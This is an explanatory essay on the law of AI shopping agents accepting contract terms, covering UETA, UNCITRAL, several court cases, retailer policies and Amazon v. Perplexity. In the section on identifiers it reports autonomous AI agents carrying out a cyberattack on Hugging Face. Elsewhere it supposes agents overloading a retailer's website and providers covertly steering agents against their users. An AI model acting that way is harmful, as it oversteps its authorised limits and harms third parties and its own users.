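# Requiring AI agents to accept binding terms before they can transact

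## What registration, identifiers and terms are meant to do

An AI agent is software that chooses and takes actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Some agents now buy goods, book travel, move money and agree to contracts for people and companies. Lawyers, AI researchers, payment companies and legislators have proposed conditions that an agent should meet before it may do so. Some proposals require somebody to register the agent first, some require it to carry a traceable identifier, and others require the agent or somebody behind it to accept binding terms. They all aim to ensure that anyone harmed by an agent's transaction can find someone who must take responsibility for it. They differ on who that should be and on whether an agreement is a good way to achieve this.

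### One purchase

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a television that works well with a games console and costs no more than $600. The user is the principal, meaning the person or company for whom an agent acts. Lawyers have long used the term for the client of a human agent. The provider is the company that builds or runs the agent and offers it to users. The user accepted the provider's terms months ago, when opening the account, and has linked a payment card with a spending limit. OpenAI unveiled a roughly similar system, "Wallet", in November 2026. It connects to the large card networks and lets agents pay within limits that the customer sets (Wahba, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, 2026).

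The agent compares a dozen shops and chooses one as the counterparty, the other side of the transaction. The checkout page has a box labelled "I agree to the terms of sale". The terms include a 14-day return period, a 15% restocking fee and arbitration for disputes. The user will never read them. The agent ticks the box, fills in the user's card number and address, and pays $600. Ticking the box is what lawyers call assent, an act that the law treats as agreement to a contract's terms. It is harder to say whose assent it was, and much of the debate depends on the answer.

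AI agents often make mistakes such as buying a television that handles a games console badly. In the autumn of 2026, the card network Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Wahba reports that only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents did not ask the right questions, such as whether the television had to work for games.

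Returning the set costs $90, and somebody has to pay it. The user chose to delegate and would have benefited from a good purchase. Under ordinary agency law, a principal is responsible for what an agent does within its actual authority (what the principal told it to do) or its apparent authority (what the principal's conduct lets the other side reasonably believe it may do). *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), by the law professor Gillian Hadfield and the economist Andrew Koh, discusses this limit. The shop could not have known about the console, so its claim against the user looks fairly good. Still, the user had no practical way to check the agent's choice before it paid.

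The provider was better placed to prevent the error and probably has more money, though its terms may exclude this kind of loss. The shop could absorb the cost of the return as part of doing business with agents. The bank that issued the card could reverse the payment, but major US banks have been telling customers that they may have to pay for their agents' mistakes, according to Michelle (2026), in *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes*.

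While comparing prices, the agent might also send so many requests to a small retailer's website that the site goes down for an afternoon. The terms of sale that the agent accepted elsewhere don't help this retailer, because it is a third party that sold nothing to the user or the agent and had no agreement with either.

### Why the agent cannot be the debtor

Nobody can usefully demand payment from the agent itself, because it is not a legal person, meaning a human or an entity such as a company that can own property, make contracts and defend a claim in court. The money on the card it uses belongs to the user, and the servers belong to the provider or to a firm that rents them out. Hadfield and Koh observe that before people could sue agents directly, the law would have to require agents to hold assets in their own names, under their own control, that a court could seize.

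Even if agents had assets, it would be hard to determine which agent owed the debt. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) note that people can fork an agent into separate versions, clone it or merge it with others, and that an identity system has to work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds and for agents that exist for 20 years. The provider in the example might have run one copy to search, another to compare and another to pay, and deleted all of them within a minute. A creditor would then be looking for an agent that no longer exists, or that exists in a thousand identical copies.

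Hadfield thinks lawmakers could decide what counts as one "instance" of an agent, much as they already define the boundaries of a company. *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents* (2024) points out that companies are artificial too, and that the law requires a company to have a unique name and to dissolve formally before it can disappear. That seems right, but somebody would have to write the rules for agents, and until then it is unsettled what "the agent" in a contract refers to.

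Deterrence is also a problem. A human buyer who keeps choosing the wrong televisions loses commissions and eventually clients. The law professor Noam Kolt argues in *Governing AI Agents* (2026) that the usual remedies for unreliable agents (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) might not work on software that makes uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. If so, taking $90 from an agent's own account would compensate the shop but might not change what the next copy does. To change that, the cost would probably have to reach someone who trains, configures or instructs the agent.

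### Registering, identifying, accepting and paying

Proposals in this area often combine four functions that can exist separately: registering an agent, identifying it in a transaction, having someone accept terms, and assigning liability.

Registering an agent means entering it in a public or private record that links it to a responsible person. Hadfield compared this with starting a business in the United States, where the founder has to give the state a unique name, a physical address and the name of someone others can sue. A registry alone gives officials a list of agents, but the list is of little use to an online television shop that cannot tell which entry, if any, matches the browser session filling in its checkout form.

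An agent identifier is a code or credential that marks an agent and that others can trace to information about the agent or its principal. Hadfield and colleagues compare their version to a licence plate. The code means little by itself, but a shop or someone the agent has harmed can ask the registry to trace it to a legal person. Checking would be optional, so a shop selling socks might ignore the code while a bank demanded more. Even without a registry, a credential can show that a request came from a particular company's agent, without showing which of that company's users sent it.

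Tracing matters most when the person behind an agent wants to stay hidden. In 2026, OpenAI agents acting autonomously carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the attack was eventually traced to OpenAI. Hadfield and colleagues warn that a malicious operator could hide its involvement better, and that an agent with no principal might run on poorly monitored machines. The victims would then have nobody to pursue.

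A registry entry or an identifier does not by itself create a duty to pay. A licence plate leads to a car's owner, but separate rules about accidents and insurance determine whether the owner owes anything. Identifying the person behind an agent may do little to establish liability, because few legal systems hold people liable for events they could not foresee or control, as Hadfield and Koh point out, and users increasingly give agents instructions as open-ended as "go make $1 million". A registry could therefore name the right person, and that person could still have a good defence. A statute could remove the defence by making the registered person answer for everything the agent does, but the duty to pay would then come from the statute rather than from registration.

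Accepting terms can create a duty to pay, which is a large part of its appeal. The terms can also settle returns, where disputes are heard and the most that either side can recover, so accepting them may leave the user worse off than the general law would. A shop that has an accepted contract but doesn't know who the other party is has a claim against somebody it cannot find. This is seldom a problem in ordinary retail, because the card and the delivery address already point to the user. It is a problem when the agent is the seller and has vanished with a deposit, or when the agent pays in cryptocurrency, which, as Hadfield and colleagues note, lacks an identity layer. Acceptance does not help the small retailer whose website went down, because the agent agreed to nothing there.

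A liability rule decides who bears a loss, and a legislature can make one without requiring agents to register, carry identifiers or accept terms. It could, for instance, require providers to compensate every business whose website their agents disable. A small retailer would then have a right to compensation, but it would still have to find out whose agent caused the outage, and the defendant would still need the means to pay. Hadfield argues that even when someone can trace every action back to a human, doing so is probably neither cheap nor easy, and that people enforce their rights less often when enforcement is expensive. Hardly anyone would hire an investigator over a $90 restocking fee, for example. Registration helps a liability rule most by making small claims cheap enough to bring.

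### What "the agent accepted" can mean

A shop's policy that agents must accept its terms can mean three things, and the $90 ends up in a different place under each.

On the most familiar reading, the agent binds the user when it ticks the box. The agent is treated either as a tool or as something close to a human representative. Electronic contract statutes already support a version of this reading. Under this reading, the shop can hold the user to the 14-day limit and the restocking fee, and the user can hold the shop to the sale.

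The acceptance might instead bind the provider. A provider that wants access to a shop's checkout or a card network could promise that its agents will identify themselves, stay within users' limits and stay off certain pages. If an agent breaks the promise, the shop has a claim against a company it can find. The promise would not by itself make the user owe a restocking fee, because the user is not a party to it. The same checkout may be covered by both a sale contract with the user and an access contract with the provider.

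The agent itself might instead be the party to the terms. Taken literally, this fails today because, as explained above, the agent is not a legal person that can owe anything and has no property to take. The closest proposals, including bills in Argentina and Delaware, put the agent inside a company, and the company accepts the terms.

Policies tend not to account for the possibility that an agent's tick in the terms box binds nobody. A court might find that the user never authorised acceptance of an unusual clause and that the shop had reason to know it. The sale could then remain valid under the default rules of sales law, without the restocking fee or the arbitration clause, or it could not be binding at all. A merchant that relies on acceptance therefore needs to know whose acceptance it is getting.

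### Why the question became practical in 2025 and 2026

When Hadfield asked "who are you going to sue?" in October 2024, shopping agents were mostly still being planned. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser by typing, clicking and scrolling. Meta followed in September 2026 with Muse, a free personal agent. By October banks had detected personal agents operating in customers' accounts, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*.

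The sums that AI agents spend are still small. The payment processor Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, according to New York Times reporting that Landymore summarises in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026). Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same period a year earlier, so the agents' share was about 0.05%. Research that Mastercard cited in July 2026 gives a higher estimate of 0.4% of the world's e-commerce transactions and 0.2% of their value, as Hobart-Williams notes in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (2026). The Stripe and Mastercard figures probably count different things.

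Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) puts agent orders in the week of Black Friday at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. The multiple deserves some caution because Forter sells fraud screening to online merchants, its figures cover only its own network, and the 2025 base must have been tiny.

Forter's data on how agents check out bear more directly on acceptance. Some agents use a commerce protocol, an agreed technical interface through which the shop provides a checkout. Others use the shop's ordinary pages as a human shopper would. The share of agent orders on Forter's network that went through ordinary pages rose from 15% in the week of September 7 to 80% in the week of November 23. In that later week, Muse, which buys through ordinary pages, placed over half of all agent orders. Most of these purchases now pass through forms and tick-boxes that shops designed for people, and the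 shop may not be able to tell that no person is there.

Some much larger published figures measure other things. Cloudflare, which carries a large part of the world's web traffic, says in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human, but that total includes crawlers that collect text for search engines and AI training. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports a 91% rise in AI traffic to US shops, but this counts people who clicked a link in an AI service and then shopped themselves.

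### Six views and three disputes

Six views have emerged on how to make agents' transactions answerable:

- An agent's acceptance already binds its user under existing contract law.
- Merchants, platforms and payment networks should set the terms on which agents may enter and pay.
- Every agent should be on a register that ties it to a responsible person.
- Agents should sign enforceable agreements before they trade.
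- An agent should act through a company with its own capital, which then owes the debts.
- People should be liable for what agents do, whatever the agent agreed to.

A person can hold more than one of these views. Hadfield, for example, wants registration now and thinks that direct legal responsibility for agents, with assets to back it, will probably have to follow.

The views differ on who pays when the agent owns nothing and the person behind it is missing or insolvent. They also differ on whether rules that depend on acceptance can apply to those who never accepted them, such as the retailer with the crashed website or an operator who declines to sign. Finally, they make different assumptions about whether agents keep to the terms and limits that people give them. Experiments can test those assumptions better than legal analysis can.

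## The view that an agent's acceptance already binds its user

Many lawyers who advise on AI agents think that laws passed about 25 years ago already allow an agent's acceptance to bind its user. In their view, when the agent ticked the box for the $600 television, it made a contract between the shop and the user, just as the user's own click would have, and nobody had to register the agent or sign anything new first. Stanford Law School's research project *Agentic GenAI Transaction Systems* starts from the hypothesis that existing statutes on electronic agents can "easily be leveraged" to deal with many of the problems that AI agents raise.

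The main attraction of this view is that it relies on law already in force. The shop can hold an identifiable person to the bargain, and the user has the same claim against the shop as any other customer. The law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) suggests that most online purchases may need no further analysis. If a television arrives broken or the buyer's bank declines the card, it makes no difference that an agent placed the order.

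### What the statutes provide

The main American statute is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999). The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted it as a model for the states, and 49 states and the District of Columbia have enacted it. New York has its own law on electronic signatures. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as any program or other automated means that somebody uses to start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing it. This covers both a shop's checkout software and a user's AI agent, so the television purchase involves one electronic agent on each side.

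Under section 14, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the resulting terms. The commissioners explain in their official comment that the required intention comes from "the programing and use of the machine". Their examples include a bookseller's website that automatically confirms orders and a carmaker's computer that orders parts from a supplier's computer within preset limits. On this account, consumers have been contracting with machines since the 1990s, but now they have machines too, with much more left for those machines to decide.

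Under Section 9, an electronic record, such as a completed order form, is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and the commissioners count the acts of a person's electronic agent as the person's own. The shop can prove the connection in any manner, including by showing that a password or other security procedure worked. The section is meant to keep anyone from attributing the order to a machine instead of "the person operating or programing the machine". In 1999 the operator and the programmer were usually the same person or company. With an AI agent, the user operates it and the provider builds it, and the statute has no rule for cases where their interests differ.

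Under Section 14 of UETA, a contract can form without a human present, but ordinary law determines its terms, including whether the 15% restocking fee is one of them.

Congress passed a matching rule in 2000 in E-SIGN, the federal statute on electronic signatures. Under that rule, a contract can't be denied legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Courts must look to state law and general contract principles to decide who that person is.

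The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has since written a version with AI in mind, the Model Law on Automated Contracting. It adopted the model law in July 2024 and published the text with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). A model law has no force until a country enacts it. The Commonwealth has drafted its own model law to help members adopt this and other recent UNCITRAL texts (Slaw, *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*).

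Article 5 of the UNCITRAL text has the same effect as section 14 of UETA, and Article 7 is more specific than UETA's section 9. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, that procedure governs. Otherwise the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", and an unexpected outcome is not enough on its own to change that. The law expressly covers non-deterministic systems, which can produce different outputs from the same input. To find the responsible person, UNCITRAL suggests asking who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters and who benefited. For the television, deployment and benefit point to the user, but the provider has much of the control. The user still seems the better candidate, at least in relation to the shop.

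UNCITRAL also separates attribution from liability. Attribution identifies the person behind an output, and other law then decides what that person owes.

### Automation as an excuse

Two North American decisions give this view some support, because in both the defendant blamed its software, with little or no success.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because of what a chatbot on its website had told a customer. Jake Moffatt had asked about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death, and the chatbot answered that travellers could claim the discount after buying a ticket. Another page of the site stated the actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and denied liability for the chatbot's answer. The tribunal took Air Canada to be suggesting that the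 chatbot was "a separate legal entity" and called this "a remarkable submission". Low (2024) highlighted that passage in a message to a mailing list of private-law scholars within a week of the decision. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

The decision is good authority that a company is responsible for what its chatbot says, but it is weaker support for binding shoppers to terms their agents accept. The tribunal reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, whereas a shopper's agent runs on a provider's servers and the shopper cannot inspect it. The dispute also concerned false information rather than assent to terms.

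*Internet Archive v. Shell* (2007), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, is closer to the tick-box case. The Internet Archive, a non-profit, uses an automated crawler to copy websites. Suzanne Shell's website carried a notice that anyone who copied its pages accepted her terms by doing so. The terms set a price of $5,000 a page, payable in advance, plus $50,000 for each failure to prepay, and Shell calculated that the Archive owed $100,000, according to Stanford CIS (2007). The Archive replied that it had learned of the terms only after the copying and that only a crawler, not a human, had acted for it.

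The court dismissed Shell's claims for conversion, civil theft and racketeering but let the contract claim proceed. internetcases' *Case against Internet Archive and Brewster Kahle proceeds in Colorado federal court* explains that the judge could not tell at that stage whether the Archive had known of the terms. The parties settled that April, so the court never decided whether a crawler's visit can amount to assent. The argument that only a machine had seen the terms was not enough to get the contract claim dismissed. But the issue left for trial was what the Archive knew, which weakens the view that human knowledge has become irrelevant. An AI agent that processes the terms and then ticks a box is probably a better candidate for assent than a crawler that passed over a notice.

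### Tool or representative

Lawyers who agree that the user owes the $600 can disagree about why. The commissioners treat the electronic agent as a tool, and whoever uses a tool is responsible for the results because a tool has no will of its own. UNCITRAL takes the same view. The alternative is to treat the agent like a human representative, who binds the principal only within actual or apparent authority. The two theories give the same result for an ordinary purchase but different results when the agent does something the user did not want.

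Proskauer gives the example of a user who asks for running shoes under $100 and whose agent buys a pair from Britain for £250. On the tool theory, the user is bound to the purchase at £250, because the limit was an instruction to the user's own machine that the shop never saw. Only a separate doctrine, such as the law of mistake, could release the user.

On the representative theory, the $100 limit meant that the agent had no actual authority to spend £250, so the shop has to show apparent authority. A working card and a delivery address may be enough. The shop would find that much harder if the payment credential had carried the limit in a form its software could read. A user who keeps and wears the shoes has probably ratified the purchase, or approved it after the fact, and then the agent's lack of authority no longer matters.

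Apparent authority is hard to apply when the shop thinks a person is placing the order, because the shop then has no belief about an agent's authority. This may be the usual case, since most agent orders on Forter's network now go through ordinary checkout pages. A court that wanted to protect the shop would probably have to treat the click as the user's own, which amounts to the tool theory. The representative theory also leaves the shop without a claim against the agent. A human who contracts without authority is normally liable to the other party for having claimed it, but software cannot be liable.

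Suppose the agent finds shoes for $90, but the shop's terms include an indemnity clause that makes the buyer cover the shop's legal costs if anyone sues over the shoes. No human has read the clause. On the tool theory, the user is like a shopper who ticked the "I agree" box without reading the terms. Courts usually hold such shoppers to terms they had a reasonable chance to read, unless a term is grossly unfair.

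On the representative theory, a court would ask whether accepting the clause was part of the job of buying shoes. Authority to buy generally includes whatever the purchase requires, and nobody can buy from this shop without accepting its terms. The agent would surely have authority to accept a 14-day return period. It might not have authority to accept an open-ended indemnity, much as an employee sent to buy printer paper cannot commit the company to pay for the stationer's lawsuits. In that case, the sale could stand without the indemnity clause.

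The representative theory can leave the user worse off than treating the software as a tool. Agency law generally treats what an agent learns in the course of its work as known to the principal. If that rule applied to software, a user whose agent had read the indemnity clause could not claim ignorance of it. If the software were only a tool, it would have no knowledge to attribute to the user.

The two theories can operate together. In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood, a lawyer and a researcher at Stanford's CodeX centre, treat it as settled that software can form contracts for its users under UETA. They add that agency law may also apply. UNCITRAL likewise leaves agency law in place.

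### Undoing a mistake

Several defenders of existing law rely on section 10 of UETA to address errors such as an agent buying 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. According to Stern and Greenwood, the section lets customers reverse a transaction if the agent gave them no means to prevent or correct an error, and providers cannot remove this right by contract. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* interprets the section in much the same way.

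This reading looks too generous. The right in section 10(2) covers a slip that a human makes while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent. It protects someone who types 1,000 for 100 into a shop's ordering system and gets no confirmation screen. That person must promptly tell the shop, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and not have benefited from them. In their comment, the commissioners limit the right to human error and leave errors by an electronic agent to any security procedure the parties agreed on or to the general law of mistake. The comment does not bind courts, and a user who mistyped an instruction to the provider's agent might argue that this agent was also somebody else's. But the section concerns errors in transmissions between the parties to the transaction, and the shop took no part in the exchange between the user and the agent.

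If the narrow reading is right, users who let an agent shop for them lose a legal protection and are unlikely to notice. They have a statutory right to undo a purchase if they make a typing error themselves, but have to rely on the law of mistake if their agent makes the same error.

Section 10(1) may help the user a little. If the user and the shop agreed to use a procedure for detecting errors, and the shop skipped a check that would have caught the error, a user who followed the procedure can avoid the order. But few consumers have agreed to such a procedure with a shop.

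The law of mistake is harder to use. Under the American rule, as Stern and Greenwood summarise it, a party who alone was mistaken can escape the contract if the mistake concerned a basic assumption and had a material effect, and that party did not bear the risk. The other side must also have had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcement must be unconscionable. Proskauer imagines an agent that is asked for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and orders 101 two-packs. A pet shop that receives such an order from a household might well suspect a mistake. The shop that sold the television had no reason to know about the games console, so that user would probably lose.

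The condition about risk could defeat many other claims. Stern and Greenwood ask whether agents' unreliability is now so well known that customers accept the risk just by using them. A shop could plausibly argue that they do, citing tests like Visa's, in which just over half of the shopping trips succeeded.

UNCITRAL offers countries an optional rule for the same problem. Under article 8, the other side may not rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The parties can agree to exclude article 8, and shops would probably do so in their standard terms. Under UETA, parties cannot contract out of section 10(2) or the law of mistake. However, the law of mistake itself takes account of contract terms that put the risk on one side.

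### Whose knowledge counts

Both the American rule and article 8 depend on what the other side knew, a test that is hard to apply when the other side is a program. The fullest judicial discussion of this problem is the Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and supplied most of its standing offers through a program that copied prices from other exchanges. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, which cut it off from outside prices. The number of offers on the exchange fell. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers trading with borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer.

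The best price came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had written the firm's software to offer ether at 10 bitcoin per ether whenever it lacked market data, partly so that the program would keep running. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

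The majority held that the programs had made valid contracts, even though neither side knew that a trade would happen or on what terms. It also rejected the defence of mistake, because the customers had misjudged how the exchange would behave, not the terms of the trades. Even if they had been mistaken about the terms, the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, from the time of programming until the contract was formed. The court asked whether Boonen, the programmer, knew or should have known when he wrote the program that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and whether he meant to exploit that. The trial judge had found that he did not, and B2C2 won on the contract claim.

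Judge Jonathan Mance dissented, writing that computers are "outworkers, not overlords." He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. He thought the answer was obvious, because Boonen had emailed Quoine about a "major" database breakdown when he saw them the next morning.

*Quoine* supports the view that existing law is enough when the issue is contract formation, but much less when the issue is mistake. The majority confined its reasoning to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. Boonen had chosen the price of 10 bitcoin, so a court could ask him why. When an AI agent orders 100 mugs and a shop's sales agent accepts, no engineer at the company behind either agent made that decision. A court that looked for the programmer's state of mind would often find nothing. Mance's test avoids this problem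 because it depends only on what a reasonable person would conclude from the circumstances, and article 8 of the UNCITRAL text allows a similar inquiry. A court dealing with two AI agents would probably do better to start from Mance's dissent.

### Notice that only a machine received

None of these three cases involved software that chose a product, processed the terms and accepted them for a consumer. Critics of the view think this combination matters most for the fine print. Courts enforce terms that people don't read largely because people had the chance to read them. The law firm FBT Gibbons points out that an agent's user may not have had that chance, because they never visited the page where the terms appeared. That strengthens an argument of procedural unconscionability, which is the claim that the way someone came to accept a contract was unfair.

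FBT Gibbons also finds it hard to say when and how the user agreed. The act of agreement could be the original instruction, a standing setting, the agent's click or the payment. A shop might also change its terms between the instruction and the purchase. In one of the firm's examples, an agent buys an equivalent replacement for a household product under terms that turn the purchase into a recurring subscription. The user authorised a purchase, but it is hard to read that as agreement to a subscription.

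Defenders can reasonably reply that hardly anyone reads terms of sale now, and an AI agent can at least process all of them in a second. The terms are no harsher because a machine accepted them, and FBT Gibbons itself expects judges to apply familiar doctrine to the new facts and to remain reluctant to strike out standard terms. Section 15 of UETA also helps the shop, because under it a person can receive an electronic record even if no individual is aware of it, much as someone can receive a letter without opening it.

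But that rule applies only if the record reaches a system that the recipient has designated or uses for such records, and the recipient can retrieve it. If the provider runs the agent's browser on its own servers and deletes the session a minute later, the user may have no way to retrieve the terms. Providers could easily fix this by saving a copy. Until they do, the objection that the user lacked notice seems fairly strong against surprising terms but weak against the sale itself.

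### Agents that are not human and may serve someone else

A second criticism concerns the representative theory. Agency law presumes an agent who can consent to the role, owe loyalty and pay damages for disloyalty. Software can do none of this, and Stern and Greenwood accept that an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense, but they suggest that its provider might be. A provider that operates the shopping agent for a customer could then owe the customer a fiduciary duty, one of the strictest in law, to act in the customer's best interests. Some providers' terms of service already state that an agency relationship exists. Others may prefer to call themselves independent contractors, or to maintain that the user takes every action and the provider only supplies infrastructure.

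Defenders can also rely on the tool theory, which doesn't require anyone to be loyal. The legal scholar Christina Lee raises the possibility that the provider is a hidden second principal, which would be a problem for both theories. The user gives the agent its task, but the provider has shaped how the agent carries it out, and may have done so for its own benefit. Proskauer gives the example of a developer that might program its agent to buy from a preferred partner whose offer is not the best value for the user. UETA's account of intention treats the programming and the use of the machine together, but in this example they serve different people.

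Existing law can probably settle disputes between the shop and the user. The shop delivered a television and is owed $600, no matter who steered the agent to it. If the shop secretly paid for the steering, the user could often undo the deal, because agency law generally lets a principal escape a contract that the other side obtained by secretly paying the agent. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that a provider that favours its own goods may break antitrust and consumer protection law.

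The harder dispute is between the user and the provider, and the contracting statutes barely address it. UNCITRAL expressly excludes the relationship between users and the companies that supply automated systems, which leaves it to the provider's terms of service. Proskauer found that the terms for early AI devices disclaimed responsibility for what the products did and required users to indemnify the company. A court may refuse to enforce such terms, but a user would have to litigate to find out. A rule that the agent's acceptance binds the user therefore settles the shop's claim but can leave the user paying for a choice the provider made.

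### Answers in the software

Deven Desai, a law professor, and Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, think that good engineering can deal with several of these problems. In *Responsible AI Agents* (2025) they argue that interactions between programs give people means of disciplining AI agents that may work better than the rules for human agents. A payment service, for instance, can refuse every charge above $600, even if the agent has decided to buy a $700 television. An employer who gives a human buyer a spending limit often has to trust the buyer or sue afterwards. They also want designers to use research on aligning AI with human values to give users a better chance of preventing or correcting an agent's actions. They see no reason to make agents legal persons, and hold that humans remain responsible for them.

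Greenwood and Stern propose something similar for the fine print. Shops would publish their terms in a form that software can read reliably, and the agent would check them against the user's standing preferences before buying anything. It could accept a 14-day return period on its own but ask the user about an indemnity. That would answer much of the notice objection, since the user would see only the clauses that matter.

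These measures work best when the user's wish is easy to state, such as a price cap. Proskauer also imagines an agent that books a cheap hotel in Queens for someone whose conference is in lower Manhattan, and no payment service would block that booking. The agent would have to recognise that the location was worth asking about, and Visa's agents often failed to recognise the need to ask in the case of the games console.

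For such cases, providers mostly rely on asking the user to confirm the purchase. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that many platforms still don't let their agents act entirely alone, partly for legal reasons. Confirmation protects the user from some bad purchases but makes the rest harder to undo. Someone who has approved the television on a summary screen has a weaker claim of mistake, and Stern and Greenwood note that a customer who could have corrected an error and didn't has arguably ratified the purchase. Proskauer expects that people who get used to their agents may start approving purchases without checking them. The contract would then depend again on a person's click, given about as much thought as people now give to terms of service.

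## The view that merchants, platforms and payment networks should set the terms

Online shops can refuse to serve an agent, and card networks can refuse to let it pay, without waiting for courts to decide whose assent an agent's click represents. People who favour private rules think such rules are the quickest way to govern agents, because an agent has to satisfy whoever runs the checkout before it can buy anything. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse in September 2026, the month it came out. By contrast, Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, which makes another shopping agent, began in November 2025 and has still not settled whether Amazon can legally bar that agent from its site.

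Private rules could also cover matters that the contracting statutes leave open. A card network could require providers to register their agents, keep records of what users asked for, and pay for some errors. But so far, shops have mostly used their terms to control which agents get access and to make users responsible for what the agents do.

### What the terms say

The *Terms & Conditions* (2026) of Target, an American retailer, let an agent into a customer's account only if both the customer and Target have approved it. The agent may then place orders and start returns within limits the customer sets. Its purchases are "considered transactions authorized by you", and Target disclaims responsibility for the agent's conduct. Customers must review their agents' actions and promptly report any they did not permit.

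Futurism probably went too far in taking this to mean that customers would pay for any mistake, even if the agent bought a far more expensive version of the product without their consent. One sentence in the clause treats every purchase by an authorised agent as the customer's own, but another covers only actions "within the scope of your approved permissions". Target also promises to consider those permissions, the evidence and the applicable law in any dispute. A customer whose agent spent $900 despite an approved limit of $600 would have a decent argument against paying, but the user whose $600 television handles a games console badly would not, because that agent stayed within its limit.

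Amazon's terms for agents mostly govern access to its site. Its *Conditions of Use* (2025) require an agent to give its name in every request to the site and to answer truthfully if asked whether it is a computer. The agent may not imitate human typing or solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, and it must stay off the site if Amazon asks it to. These rules were still in place in mid-September 2026, according to *Amazon Conditions of Use* (2026) by the terms tracker ConductAtlas. Amazon has announced similar rules for the software that its sellers use.

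eBay starts from a ban. Its user agreement already prohibited robots without eBay's permission, and Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents* shows that the new wording adds "buy-for-me agents" and any process that "attempts to place orders without human review". eBay says the rules keep interactions "predictable and safe" for buyers and sellers, CX Network reports. The same report notes that eBay's instructions to bots on its shopping-cart pages make an exception for Google's shopping bot.

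Providers' own terms can also make the user responsible. Amazon is a provider as well as a shop, since its assistant Alexa can order goods. Under Amazon's *Alexa Terms of Use* (2026), the account holder agrees on behalf of everyone who uses Alexa through the account. Those terms incorporate Amazon's general Conditions of Use, in which customers "accept responsibility for all activities that occur under your account or password". Read literally, this includes orders that Alexa gets wrong.

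Critics object that customers cannot negotiate these terms. If both the shop and the agent's provider disclaim responsibility for the agent, the user pays the $90 for returning the television. The research firm EMARKETER thinks Target is wise to protect itself, but notes in *Target limits liability as AI shopping assistants gain traction* that the clause leaves shoppers to monitor their agents carefully.

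Shops can reasonably reply that they did not build the agent and cannot see what the user told it. A shop that had to cover the losses from every bad choice might also raise its prices or stop serving agents. This defence is much less convincing from a provider, which designed the agent and could test it.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent called the Assistant. When a user asks, the Assistant can shop inside their password-protected Amazon account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products would not be welcome in the store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's requests in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block them. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), accused Perplexity of having "persistently refused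 to operate transparently".

Amazon sued a few days later under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and its California counterpart. The CFAA forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. The customers had given permission but Amazon had refused it, so the court had to decide whose decision counted.

On March 9, 2026, the federal district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that barred the Assistant from customers' Amazon accounts during the case. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court thought Amazon would probably win because Amazon had not authorised the access, regardless of what its customers had allowed.

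The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals suspended the order while it considered Perplexity's appeal. At the hearing in June, one judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding an injunction based on a decades-old computer fraud law, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026).

On August 4 the appeals court vacated the injunction. It held that Perplexity was unlikely to have "accessed" Amazon's computers, because the user does that with Perplexity's tool. EFF, a digital rights group, had urged the court to adopt this reading. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, had called the district court's decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to AI agents and wrote that the appeals court seemed to agree.

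The ruling favours the user's permission over the site's refusal, but the court did not have to hold that customers can overrule Amazon, because Perplexity does not need Amazon's authorisation under the CFAA if the customer is the one who accesses the account. This reasoning may be harder to apply to a provider that runs the agent's browser on its own servers, which looks more like someone accessing the shop's computers than a company whose software runs on the user's laptop does. Retail Insight Network reports that the panel limited its decision to the facts before it and said it was not setting wider principles for AI agents.

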